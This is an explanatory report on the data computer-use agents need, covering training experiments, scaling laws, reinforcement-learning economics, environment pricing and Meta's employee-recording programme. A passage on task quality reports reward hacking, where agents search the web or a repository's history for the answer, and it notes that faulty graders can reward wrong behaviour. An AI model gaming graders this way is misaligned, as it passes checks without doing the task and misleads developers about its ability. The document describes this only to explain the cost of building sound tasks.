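Estimates of how many examples an agent needs range from dozens to millions. One research team reported large gains from 78 examples. Another assembled more than 17 million and found that success on web tasks was still rising when it used all of them. These results conflict less than they seem to, because an "example" can be anything from a single click to a working session of 152,000 tokens, and the smallest datasets were used on models that had already been trained extensively on other data.

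### Agents trained on a few hundred examples or fewer

For *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (He, Jin and Liu, 2025), two people recorded 312 tasks on their own Windows computers in a single day, at about three minutes per task. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote a thought to precede each human action and proposed nine other actions that might have made sense at the same point. Nobody carried out these alternatives. Each recorded step therefore produced ten training examples, for a total of about 27,000.

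PC Agent-E is Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a larger version of the general model in the tutorial experiments, trained on this data. Training raised its success rate on 141 Windows tasks from 14.9% to 36.0%, a relative gain of 141%. Claude itself scored slightly lower, at 32.6%, or 35.4% with extended reasoning. Training on the human actions alone produced a relative gain of only 15%, to a score of about 17%. About nine tenths of the improvement therefore came from adding Claude's alternative actions, and even the human-only version included thoughts that Claude had written.

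*LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used fewer but much longer examples. Four doctoral students worked with OpenAI's GPT-5 on 78 programming and research jobs in a command-line tool, repeating each job until it succeeded. The sessions averaged 42,400 tokens, for a total of about 3.3 million. The team trained GLM-4.5, a 355-billion-parameter model, separately on these sessions and on each of three existing datasets, then tested each version on AgencyBench.

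| Data used to train GLM-4.5 | Examples | AgencyBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45.1% |
| LIMI | 78 | 73.5% |
| CC-Bench (trajectories) | 260 | 29.2% |
| AFM (web tasks) | 7,610 | 36.7% |
| AFM (programming) | 10,000 | 47.8% |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that careful selection matters more than quantity, but the table can't show this. Training on two of the larger datasets made the model worse, which suggests that they were poorly suited to the test. The datasets also differ in subject, format and teacher, so size is only one of several possible explanations for the results. The advertised 53.7% improvement over the 10,000-example dataset is relative and amounts to 25.7 percentage points.

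AgencyBench is also a narrow test. It has ten tasks, and the model worked on them with the same command-line tool as in training. The paper illustrates its queries with a Gomoku board game built in five stages, and one of the ten test tasks is a Gomoku game with much the same stages. The example may come from the benchmark, but if it comes from the training data, the model trained on a task very similar to one in the test.

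The average of seven other scores, for customer service, programming and scientific computing, rose only from 42.1% to 45.6% with the tool, and from 48.7% to about 50% without it. The paper reports a larger gain with the tool, from 43.0% to 57.2%, but those averages include AgencyBench, and averaging the individual scores gives 54.0% rather than 57.2%. LIMI is good evidence that 78 sessions can teach a strong model to work well in a particular setting, but weak evidence that they make it a better agent in general.

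### Results that keep improving with more data

*OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) collected 22,625 human trajectories from more than 140 applications and 190 websites. The tasks are fairly long, averaging 18.6 steps. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data, including some trajectories outside the published set, and tested it on OSWorld, which runs on Linux. The success rate rose from 9.8% with 7,000 Linux trajectories to 18.5% with 27,000 trajectories, of which 17,000 came from Windows and macOS.

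Going from 7,000 to 27,000 is almost two doublings, so each doubling raised the success rate by about 39% of its previous value. The team's other comparisons, averaged over three benchmarks, show similar gains of 37% per doubling for Linux data and 44% for Windows and macOS data. This rate can't last, since four more doublings would take the score from 18.5% to about 68%. But these curves don't suggest that a few hundred trajectories are enough.

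PC Agent-E and OpenCUA's largest agent can be roughly compared because both started from the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B. PC Agent-E, trained on 312 enriched trajectories, scored 14.9% on OSWorld. OpenCUA-72B, trained on more than 40,000 trajectories, scored about 45% on a corrected version of the benchmark. Some of the difference has other causes, since PC Agent-E trained only on Windows, and OpenCUA-72B also trained on a large amount of general data and on tasks in locating buttons and fields. Still, a threefold gap suggests that the model could have learned more from additional recordings. The PC Agent-E paper didn't test more than 312 trajectories.

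The 17 million examples come from ScaleCUA, by Liu and colleagues. Almost all of them are single screenshots in which the model has to find an element, such as a button. Only 19,000 are trajectories, and about 15,000 of those come from a program that clicked at random. Adding these random trajectories to public data raised a small model's success rate from 8.4% to 14.3% on a web benchmark and from 7.9% to 8.5% on OSWorld.

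When Liu and colleagues trained on growing shares of the dataset, most scores rose roughly with the logarithm of its size and levelled off after about 75%. Half the data was enough for a competitive score on a difficult test of finding screen elements, while success on web tasks rose almost linearly up to the full dataset. Millions of screenshots don't seem to replace complete trajectories. With up to 50 steps per task, the 32-billion-parameter ScaleCUA agent scored 17.7% on OSWorld, compared with 34.1% for the OpenCUA agent of the same size, which was trained on about 38,000 trajectories.

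### What the model already knew and what a teacher supplied

The usual explanation for why such small datasets work is that they draw out abilities the model already has. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (CodeArts Model Team, 2026) states that a few good trajectories are enough once pretraining has given the model an adequate understanding of code and tools. The team trained a large model on fewer than 1,000 trajectories for HarmonyOS, Huawei's operating system, and 61.3% of the model's projects then compiled, a relative gain of 43%.

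If this explanation is right, a weaker model trained on the same examples should reach a lower score. Xiao and colleagues also trained GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters, on their 78 sessions. Its AgencyBench score rose from 17.0% to 34.3%, still below the 45.1% that the larger model achieved without that training.

Small datasets should also add little where neither the student nor the teacher has the necessary knowledge. PC Agent-E's results fit this prediction. On the 42 tasks with the office program LibreOffice, the untrained model scored 0%, Claude 2.4% and PC Agent-E 4.8%, although the agent made large gains in web browsers and system settings. He et al. also examined 50 tasks that only the trained agent completed, along with tasks that both versions failed, and found that the trained agent planned better and corrected more of its own mistakes. But both versions sometimes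 failed because they didn't know how a particular program worked.

The teacher model also adds information, so drawing out existing ability is only part of the explanation. In OpenCUA, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote detailed reasoning for each step, including comments on the human's mistakes. An agent trained on 27,000 trajectories without this reasoning scored 4.4% on OSWorld, less than half the score of one trained on 7,000 trajectories with it. The full method also showed the model more of its history and mixed in other kinds of data, so the reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

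Because these experiments distill from GPT-5 or Claude, a count of 78 or 312 examples leaves out the data those models learned from, including any action data their developers bought or generated. A small company that distills from them doesn't need to collect that data itself. The developer of the strongest available model has no better model to distill from, so these experiments are little help in estimating how much data it needs.

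A small dataset may also have been filtered from a larger one. Xiao and colleagues chose 18 of their 78 tasks from several thousand candidates. The CodeArts team collected many trajectories, used a statistical model to discard unpromising ones, and had a language model extract the useful segments from the rest. Training on these segments takes less computing power, but the team still had to produce the trajectories it discarded.

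### Scaling laws for imitation

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates performance to the amount of computing power, data or model parameters. Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, fitted such formulas for eight Atari games and for NetHack, a much harder game in which players explore randomly generated dungeons. For a computing budget C, the best number of recorded game steps, D, follows

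D = b × C^β

where b and β are constants estimated from the runs. For the highest NetHack score, β was 0.49. With 100 times as much computing power, a developer should therefore use 100^0.49, or about 9.5, times as many game steps, and spend the rest on a model with about 10.5 times as many parameters.

The formulas remained accurate for larger agents. With 40 billion steps, the prediction error was almost exactly as forecast, and the game scores were slightly better. The best agent scored 7,784 with the test character, well above the previous record of 4,504 for agents trained only on recordings. But AutoAscend, the hand-written program it imitated, averaged 17,274, and the fitted curve levels off well below that.

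One likely reason is that the imitator lacked information, a limit that more computing power can't remove (see the section on theory). AutoAscend tracks much of the game's past and consults the player's inventory. The imitator predicted AutoAscend's actions better when it could see up to 4,096 earlier steps, and better still when it could also see the inventory. In the simpler Atari games, imitators did reach the expert's score, usually with less than a billion steps.

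AutoAscend can play as many games as researchers want, but people can't. Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, used 8.6 years of human play in the video game *Bleeding Edge*. They fitted the prediction error L as

L(N, D) = N_c/N^α + D_c/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, and N_c, D_c, α, β and E are fitted constants. This β is different from the exponent above. E is the error that would remain with unlimited data and parameters. The table shows how much more data is needed, according to each study's results, when computing power grows a hundredfold.

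| What the model learns | Exponent for data | Data needed with 100 times the computing power |
|---|---|---|
| NetHack actions, for the lowest prediction error | 0.39 | 6 times |
| NetHack actions, for the highest score | 0.49 | 9.5 times |
| *Bleeding Edge* actions, each image split into 540 tokens | 0.68 | 23 times |
| *Bleeding Edge* actions, each image as one input | 0.34 | 5 times |
| *Bleeding Edge* images, each split into 540 tokens | 0.37 | 5.5 times |

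The two rows for *Bleeding Edge* actions cover the same game and players, and differ because of how the model receives the images. When an image takes up 540 tokens and an action 16, an imitator gets feedback only on the action tokens, about 3% of the total. A model that predicts the next image gets feedback on the other 97%. Actions are also vague evidence of a player's intent, since a player might walk straight ahead to chase an enemy, escape one or reach a checkpoint.

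The exponents are uncertain because they depend on how the curve is fitted. For models that take each image as one input, Pearce and colleagues' second fitting method gives 0.53 instead of 0.34, or 11 times the data instead of 5. The 0.68 for the other models comes from the second method, because they had not trained long enough for the first. Using the second method for both narrows the difference from 23 versus 5 times the data to 23 versus 11.

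Pearce and colleagues argue that prediction error becomes an unreliable measure of an agent's performance mainly when a model trains repeatedly on a limited dataset. They reanalysed results from Tuyls and colleagues, whose models trained on each example only once, and found a correlation stronger than −0.94 between error and score in every game they checked. Those agents copied a single skilled player, so the relationship may be weaker for agents trained on recordings of many employees with different habits.

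The curves for robots and for FDM-1 in earlier sections show similar steady improvement. Developers can use these laws to decide how to divide a budget and to estimate roughly how much the next increase will improve results, provided that the new data resembles the old. They can't use them to work out how much data would make an agent competent at a particular job.

### How little a pass-or-fail result conveys

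RL can produce unlimited trajectories, but it may learn very little from each one. If an attempt succeeds with probability p and the grader returns only pass or fail, the result conveys on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. At a success rate of 50%, this is 1 bit. At 1%, it is about 0.08 bits, because a failure is almost certain and therefore tells the learner almost nothing. The last column below applies this to the method from the first section that compares attempts within a group, and learns nothing when all of them end the same way.

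| Success rate | Most information per attempt | Chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 99% |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 57% |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 0.8% |

Suppose an agent has to reconcile a month of expense reports, each attempt takes 50,000 tokens, and 1% of attempts succeed. The agent then generates about 620,000 tokens for each bit of information it gets from the grader. An agent trained by imitation gets a correct answer to compare with at every action, and a model in pretraining gets one at every token.

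For a given agent, many tasks are in the bottom rows of this table. When Wang and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter OpenCUA agent attempt each OSWorld task 16 times, with up to 50 steps per attempt, it solved 39.2% of the tasks at least once. The agent would have learned nothing from pass-or-fail grading of its attempts at the other 60.8%.

Developers can increase the information that each attempt provides. A grader that checks four independent conditions separately can return up to four bits. The rewards for partial progress on verified websites, described earlier, use this idea. Choosing tasks that the agent solves about half the time, as DreamGym's task generator does, also increases the information per attempt. If training includes predicting the software's responses, the agent can learn from those as well, and they contain far more information than the final mark.

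A bit of information from a grader may also be more useful than a bit from a random web page. Twenty bits are enough to pick one option out of a million, so a few well-targeted results can change an agent's behaviour considerably if pretraining has already supplied good options. Seventy-eight examples seem to be enough under the same condition.

### Ord's analysis of RL scaling

In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that RL is an inefficient way of using computing power to improve language models. Ord estimated that a model gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of computing power from RL as from pretraining. Ord also compared the gains from more RL with the gains from letting the finished model reason for longer about each question. In the results Ord examined, 10 times as much RL improved performance as much as 3 times as much reasoning, and 10,000 times as much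 RL improved it as much as 100 times as much reasoning. Multiplying RL by r therefore had about the same effect as multiplying reasoning by √r.

Ord concluded that AI companies briefly made cheap gains from RL because they started with so little of it, and that further increases would soon require enormous budgets. On this view, RL is useful mainly because it teaches models to benefit from longer reasoning, which users then have to pay for with every question.

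Critics replied that compute for RL and compute for longer reasoning aren't interchangeable, because a model without RL eventually stops improving however long it reasons, and RL raises that limit. One critic doubted that a purely pretrained model could match its RL-trained successor just by reasoning 100 times longer. Ord agreed that RL makes longer reasoning productive, but maintained that the benefit still requires compute for both.

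Another objection, which Ord accepted, was that a constant inefficiency could not explain RL's flatter curve. If RL were 10,000 times less efficient throughout training, its curve would start later but rise just as steeply against the logarithm of computing power. A flatter curve requires efficiency to fall as training goes on, which could happen if attempts get longer. In the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, answers grew from about 500 to 9,000 tokens over some 8,000 training steps. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total computing power grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the computing power allows only 10 times the steps.

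The same critic thought that a shortage of tasks might be part of the problem. While RL used little computing power, companies found it easier to add more than to build new tasks, and an agent learns less and less from repeating old ones. The critic expected results to improve once companies expanded both together. By Ord's figures, a gain that takes 10 times as much pretraining would take about 1,000 times as much RL, while the critic guessed between 30 and 100 times. Both estimates rest on thin evidence from 2024 and 2025 models, but even if the critic's lower one is right, making up for missing data with RL takes a lot of computing power.

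### Longer tasks and the effective horizon

In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra used a related idea to forecast when very powerful AI might arrive. Cotra defined a task's "effective horizon length" as the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. The total experience needed for training is the number of such tests multiplied by the horizon. Ten million tests would take about 116 days of experience with a one-second horizon, but more than 9,000 years with a horizon of an eight-hour working day. Long tasks would therefore require far more data, although Cotra was very uncertain about the correct horizon and considered values from about a second to many years.

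Developers have since avoided most of this multiplication. Pretraining gives feedback after every token and imitation gives it after every action, so a trajectory of 18.6 steps provides feedback 18.6 times instead of once. They usually start RL only after the model can complete some tasks. Software agents built this way now often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more, which is strong evidence that agents don't have to learn long tasks entirely from feedback on long tasks.

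Cotra's arithmetic still applies when the only useful signal comes at the end of a task. A faulty approval rule in an expense system may not cause trouble until the annual audit, and nobody can tell from a single click whether the rule was sound. Earlier signs that predict the outcome can shorten the horizon, but someone has to know which signs those are.

### Which quantities matter

The number of trajectories can be misleading because an agent may learn details specific to one environment. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT?* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by renaming the actions in 16 environments. The tasks stayed the same, and the agents still received a written description of what each action did.

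AgentLM-14B, which had trained on trajectories from some of these environments, scored 61.2 on WebShop with the original names, 4.4 when synonyms replaced them, and 3.1 when meaningless symbols did. GPT-3.5, which had no such training, improved from 46 to 56.4 with synonyms and 50.5 with symbols. Symbols could also confuse an untrained model. GPT-5-mini dropped from 36.2 to 1.3 with symbols but still scored 34.2 with synonyms.

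In another test, on ALFWorld's household tasks, training raised Qwen3-14B's score from 50.5 to 55 with the original names. With new names, the trained model averaged 40, while the untrained model averaged 47. More trajectories from the same interface would probably not have fixed this. An agent trained on 10,000 recordings of one expense system could fail in the same way after an update that renames its commands.

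Action data from different environments transfers better, though imperfectly. In OpenCUA, Windows and macOS trajectories improved results on Linux, but Linux trajectories improved them more. In the robot experiments with handheld grippers, demonstrations with new places and objects also kept helping long after repeated demonstrations had stopped helping.

Base-model quality probably matters most when data is scarce, because a better model needs to learn less from the examples. Two models trained on the same 78 sessions scored almost 40 points apart on AgencyBench. However, even with a better base model, an agent needs a company's records or access to its systems to learn that company's unwritten rules.

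The effect of adding distinct tasks is harder to separate from the effect of repeating trajectories of the same task. *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that earlier work on coding agents, from SWE-Gym with fewer than 500 successful trajectories to SWE-smith with more than 50,000 tasks, did not systematically vary quality and quantity at small scales. Counts of tasks and trajectories also don't fully measure the amount of data, since PC Agent-E improved when each step came with more alternative actions while the number of tasks and trajectories stayed at 312. A developer with a strong base model and a limited budget should therefore record new software and new tasks before collecting more repetitions. No study described here varies environments, tasks and trajectories separately with the same base model, so these studies don't show how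 many repetitions would improve an agent as much as one new environment.

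## What AI developers buy, build and record

The experiments described so far mostly used small models and public data. The companies that train the strongest models publish little about their own action data, but their spending shows which sources they expect to be useful. Spending doesn't measure how much each source contributed to a model. Developers train each model on many sources at once and rarely publish a comparison with one source removed, although Singhal and colleagues at NVIDIA did.

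One episode comes close to such a comparison. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. (Patel here is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not the podcaster quoted in the first section.) If this is right, about 18 months of improvement came from later stages of training, above all from RL. But OpenAI was also buying large amounts of data in this period, so the episode doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better tasks and how much from more computing power.

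### What developers buy

For the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at companies that build environments, leading AI developers, and newer, smaller AI developers. Their early 2026 article reports that environments and tasks are usually sold together. The environment might be a copy of Airbnb, a spreadsheet program or a Bloomberg terminal. Each task adds an instruction and a grader. One copied program can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has only one, because restoring a repository to an earlier state takes little work.

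Developers started with mathematics and programming because the answers are easy to check. By early 2026, interviewees expected much of the growth to come from office work, such as updating customer records, building pivot tables and filing expense reports. Developers are therefore paying for agents to practice the kind of work that leaves the fewest usable records.

Developers use environments mainly for RL. An employee of one supplier estimated that customers ask for RL environments 10 to 20 times as often as for benchmarks. Developers also save successful attempts and train on them by imitation, which needs only one good trajectory per task and can work without a reliable grader. One founder said that developers behind the leaders do more of this because RL is hard to run on a large scale. Suppliers often don't know how their customers divide their use of an environment between RL and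 imitation.

A simulation that a developer buys once can also build up an archive of records for training later models. According to Kourabi and Patel, developers store the trajectories from earlier RL runs and add them to mid-training, the stage between pretraining and the final training. Their example is a code model from Meta whose mid-training data included such trajectories.

### What environments and tasks cost

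The prices below come from a small number of people and date from around January 2026.

| Item | Reported price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of an ordinary website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Detailed copy of a complex product, such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One task | Mostly $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One contract | Often six or seven figures per quarter | Barber and Denain |

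Two founders independently said that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive rights. The $300,000 figure comes from a single interviewee.

The tasks for a simple website can cost more than the copy of the site. At $500 each, 300 tasks would cost $150,000, compared with $20,000 for the copy. Kourabi and Patel write that OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies to train ChatGPT Agent. At their price of $20,000 each, 300 copies would cost $6 million without tasks.

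Total budgets are much larger. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. They compare this with a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development computing in 2026. Although the two companies differ in size, environments are clearly the smaller expense. They are no less important, because computing power used on bad tasks is largely wasted.

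### How much computing power a task uses

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that this risk of waste justifies high prices. They work at Mechanize, which sells environments, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Their estimate has four steps:

1. An attempt at a task from SWE-bench Verified took about 20,000 tokens, and newer tasks took about 100,000. If length grows fivefold in a year, an attempt will soon take 500,000.
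2. At $15 per million tokens, the price that customers then paid for output from xAI's Grok 4, one attempt costs $7.50.
3. With 64 attempts per task, as in the training of DeepSeek-R1, a task uses $480 of computing power in one training run.
4. If the developer uses the task in five runs, the total is $2,400.

They write that spending only $100 to create the task would make little sense at that cost. In August 2025, they predicted that developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Five months later, only the top of the usual range, $200 to $2,000, had reached that level.

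Most of the $2,400 depends on the first step. With the 100,000 tokens that Erdil and colleagues observed at the time, the cost would be $96 per run, or $480 over five runs. The price in the second step also includes the seller's margin, so it is higher than the cost of running the computers. They use it because a developer could sell the same computing power to customers, which is reasonable if those customers exist.

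Ryan Greenblatt gave a lower estimate in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), a post that mainly disputes whether better environments will speed up AI progress beyond its existing trend. Greenblatt guessed that a long attempt costs $0.10 to $1 and that a developer might make 100 to 1,000 attempts, for a total of $10 to $1,000 per task. This range covers one training run, and Mechanize's comparable figure of $480 falls within it. The two estimates differ more on the cost of an attempt, which is $7.50 in Mechanize's estimate and at most $1 in Greenblatt's.

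Expensive computing doesn't by itself make expensive tasks worthwhile, because that also depends on how many cheap tasks fail. Suppose a $100 task is usable half the time, roughly the feasible share that Zhang and colleagues found on their unrepaired websites, and a $1,000 task is usable 95% of the time. Dividing the combined cost of a task and its computing power by the usable share gives the cost of each usable task:

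| Computing power per task | With $100 tasks | With $1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $300 | $1,105 |
| $480 | $1,160 | $1,558 |
| $2,400 | $5,000 | $3,579 |

In this invented example, the expensive tasks are the better buy once computing power costs more than $900 per task. Mechanize's lifetime figure is well above that, and most of Greenblatt's range is below it. The example makes cheap tasks look worse than necessary, because a developer can try each task a few times and drop any that are never solved. It also leaves out the worse case, in which a faulty grader rewards the wrong behaviour and the agent learns from it.

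Public records are a much cheaper source of programming tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, an automated pipeline that turned 450,000 pull requests into 21,336 tasks that passed its checks. They also report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. At $200 to $2,000 each, that many tasks would have cost about $5 million to $49 million. Private code can be valuable for the same reason, and Kourabi and Patel believe some buyers acquire defunct startups just to make environments from their repositories. Office work has no comparable public archive, so developers have to pay people to write most of the tasks.

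### Why more money doesn't quickly buy more good tasks

Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality. In a bug-fixing task, for instance, the agent may search the web for the solution or look through the repository's history for the version in which a programmer fixed the bug. One founder said that finding and closing such loopholes takes many rounds of testing. Reward hacking was still a leading concern in early 2026, although models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

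Tasks also have to be hard but possible. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% success rate, eight attempts have a 15% chance of including a success, while 64 have a 73% chance. Making more attempts therefore lets a developer train on harder tasks, but requires proportionally more computation. Once the agent succeeds about 70% of the time, the developer may discard the task and need a new one.

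Finding experts to write tasks is apparently easier than managing them and checking their work. Interviewees described this oversight as the main limit on scale, partly because a contractor may secretly have a language model write the task. One founder said this difficulty kept the company from earning more. A researcher at an AI developer complained that many website copies are programmed quickly with AI help, full of bugs, and useless for training.

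Greenblatt calculates that $1 billion would buy 10 million environments at $100 each, or 100,000 at $10,000 each. The interviews suggest that a developer would struggle to get 10 million good ones at any price, at least while people have to check them. The experiments described earlier, with automatic verification and self-made bugs, are attempts to remove this limit. They have made the most progress in programming, where a computer can run the tests.

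Simulated environments also depend on human experts. Kourabi and Patel explain that software engineers build the environment, while people from the relevant profession, such as finance professionals or doctors, create the workflows, write expected solutions and specify how to grade the results. The agent works out the individual steps, but experts set the goal and the grading standard, so much of what the agent learns comes from human knowledge collected for this purpose.

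### Buying from others and building in-house

Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, is often a new company's first customer, and wants many suppliers to compete so that prices fall. They say OpenAI uses fewer suppliers but spends more on data overall, and is building its own team to avoid paying the suppliers' margins. Google already owns Docs, Sheets and Gmail, so it doesn't have to buy imitations of them. Other developers have to get access to such software or copy it. According to Barber and Denain, some software companies have formed partnerships with AI developers, while Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent.

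Meta has moved many of its own employees into this kind of work. In March 2026 it created an applied AI engineering organisation to help build what an internal memo called a "data engine" for its models (Fortune, 2026). Three months later, *Meta's months-old AI unit is a soul-crushing gulag* relayed a Wired report on what appears to be the same unit. It had about 6,500 engineers and product managers, whose assigned work included writing puzzles and coding problems to train AI. Some said they had been told to join or quit.

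If each of these employees cost Meta $200,000 a year, the unit would cost $1.3 billion a year, more than the sum Anthropic had reportedly discussed. They may not all write tasks full-time, so this is only a rough indication of scale. That scale suggests that Meta, which also uses outside suppliers, could not get everything it wanted from them.

### Meta's recordings of its employees

A copied program doesn't show how people use the original at work. In April 2026, Meta began to record this directly by logging its employees' clicks and keystrokes in a programme called the Model Capability Initiative. According to internal memos quoted in Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), the programme was meant to improve the company's models at things they still did badly, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts.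 The software ran on a list of work applications and websites, including Gmail, Google Chat and the code editor VS Code, according to Entrepreneur's *‘This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable’*.

Direct logging captures the keyboard shortcuts that labellers of screen video often miss. If 20,000 employees had used the listed applications for four hours a day, they would have produced 80,000 hours of records a day, twice the total that contractors recorded for FDM-1. But the software took only occasional snapshots of the screen, which would have left many clicks without the matching image that imitation requires.

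Meta employees could not opt out of the data collection at first. Some feared that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that the resulting agents would replace them, according to NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI*, relaying a Business Insider report. Meta's layoffs of 8,000 people in May added to these fears. One employee used Anthropic's Claude to analyse the program's log files and concluded that it also recorded websites visited, code changes and the contents of the clipboard. Managers disputed this, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Isn't Scrapping Its Controversial Employee Tracking Programme*. Clipboard records would be useful for training, but they could include passwords that people had copied.

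More than 1,500 employees had signed a petition against the programme by early June. Meta then let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for an exemption, according to a memo obtained by Reuters and cited in Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees*. The petition later reached nearly 2,000 signatures, according to the BBC's *Meta halts worker tracking for AI training due to privacy fears*.

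In late June, an engineer discovered that employees across the company could access the recorded data. It included private conversations, performance information and transcriptions, according to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project* (2026). Meta switched the programme off within hours and said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that the programme had not met the standards set in its own privacy review, according to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. The programme was still suspended in mid-September, according to Business Standard. Meta says it has not cancelled the programme and that participation would be voluntary if it returned.

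It isn't clear whether Meta trained a model on the data. NDTV reports that a Meta manager said in July that the company had not used it for its latest models, while Bosworth said the same month that it had been more useful than expected. Both could be true if researchers tested the data but didn't use it in a released model, but Meta has not explained what it did. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Muse Spark, updated in July, doesn't mention workplace recordings, though its categories are broad and include data that unspecified "Meta personnel" curated and enriched. Meta evidently expected the recordings to be valuable enough to justify a conflict with its staff, but the episode doesn't show how valuable they were.

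The law also limits who can make such recordings. American employees have little protection against monitoring by their employer, and Meta recorded only staff in the United States. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to have a legal basis for processing personal data, disclose what they collect, and handle sensitive data more strictly. Valerio De Stefano, a legal scholar at York University, thinks a programme like Meta's would probably violate the regulation, according to The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents*. Employees' consent may not be enough, because a recording of their email also shows messages from people who have not consented.

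### Past work and product logs

The old presentations and spreadsheets that OpenAI reportedly requested from contractors (see the first section) are a different kind of record. An agent can't imitate a finished spreadsheet step by step, but the spreadsheet could become part of a task. OpenAI's benchmark GDPval shows how this might work. OpenAI developed its more than 1,000 tasks, from 44 occupations, with experts who had 14 years' experience on average. The model receives an instruction and supporting documents, and other experts choose between its result and a human professional's.

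A contractor's old spreadsheet could serve as the human result, with the instruction written afterwards. The agent would then learn its own way of reaching a similar result through RL. This would give developers realistic office-work goals, which are hard to invent, but they would still need a grader that can judge a spreadsheet different from the original. The contractor may also have no right to share a former employer's files or its clients' data.

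Developers can also train agents on data from people who use their products for work. Kourabi and Patel write that carefully selected user data has allowed Cursor and Windsurf, which make AI tools for programmers, to train competitive models without the resources of a leading developer. Barber and Denain also name Cursor as a company that can build training tasks from user data. Logs of product use have several advantages over Meta's recordings. Users bring real tasks and often describe them in words, and the agent's actions and the software's responses are already in digital form. The user's next action, such as keeping or deleting the agent's code, can also serve as a rough grade, though people sometimes keep code with faults they haven't noticed.

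These logs also contain an agent's mistakes and people's responses to them, which archives of purely human work lack. But they mostly cover tasks people already use agents for. If an agent is too bad at expense reports for anyone to use it for them, its developer will collect few logs of expense reports. Google could avoid this problem because hundreds of millions of people use its office software without an agent. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel thought it was mainly a matter of time and internal politics before Google trained its Gemini models on how people use that software.

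### What developers disclose

Developers that release their models openly tend to give the most detail, especially about programming. Earlier sections described the environments built from public code for GLM-5 and MiniMax-M2, and the 10 million trajectories behind Qwen's simulators. DeepSeek's figure of 24,667 tasks is a similar disclosure. Kourabi and Patel also report that Moonshot, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, has infrastructure that can run more than 10,000 environments at once. These figures show how much material or capacity a developer had, but they can't be used to work out how much each resource contributed to a model's benchmark score.

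Purchased data is harder to trace. Kourabi and Patel believe that the American data company Surge sells to Moonshot and to Z.ai, which develops the GLM models. They also believe that access to RL environments "played a huge part" in the abilities of Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6, but they do not compare these models with versions trained without those environments. If they are right, the tasks taken from public code are only part of what made these models good agents.

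Meta's summary for Muse Spark follows a form that the European Union requires for general-purpose models. It confirms that Meta trained the model on people's interactions with its AI, data from Facebook and Instagram, private datasets from other companies, and synthetic data. The synthetic data includes "ideal responses" and "golden training datasets" generated by other models. Meta reports the amount of data only as more than 10 trillion tokens each for text, images with video, and audio. The form has no category for action data, so a reader could not detect even 100 billion tokens of agent trajectories in those totals.

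## Forecasts of progress and their dependence on action data

In 2025, Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken predicted that agents would use computers reliably by the end of 2026. A user could then ask an agent to do their taxes, and it would search their email and shopping orders, write to people for missing invoices, ask about doubtful expenses and file the form. The podcaster Patel, who had interviewed them, expected this to take longer, and much of the disagreement was about data. In June 2025 he gave even odds that an agent could do a small business's taxes by 2028 as well as a competent manager could in a week.

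### Why Patel expected slower progress

One of Patel's reasons was the length of rollouts. An agent may have to work on a task for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, and processing screenshots takes more computing power than processing text. Training therefore gets fewer results from the same computing budget.

He also thought there was too little data, since no large collection of computer use existed for pretraining. He quoted Mechanize, the environment company, which compared the situation to training GPT-4 on all the text available in 1980. Even with enough computing power, there would have been far too little text. The comparison explains why computing power alone might not produce good agents, but it leaves out that developers today can pay for recordings or have agents generate trajectories, while a developer in 1980 could only have waited for people to write more.

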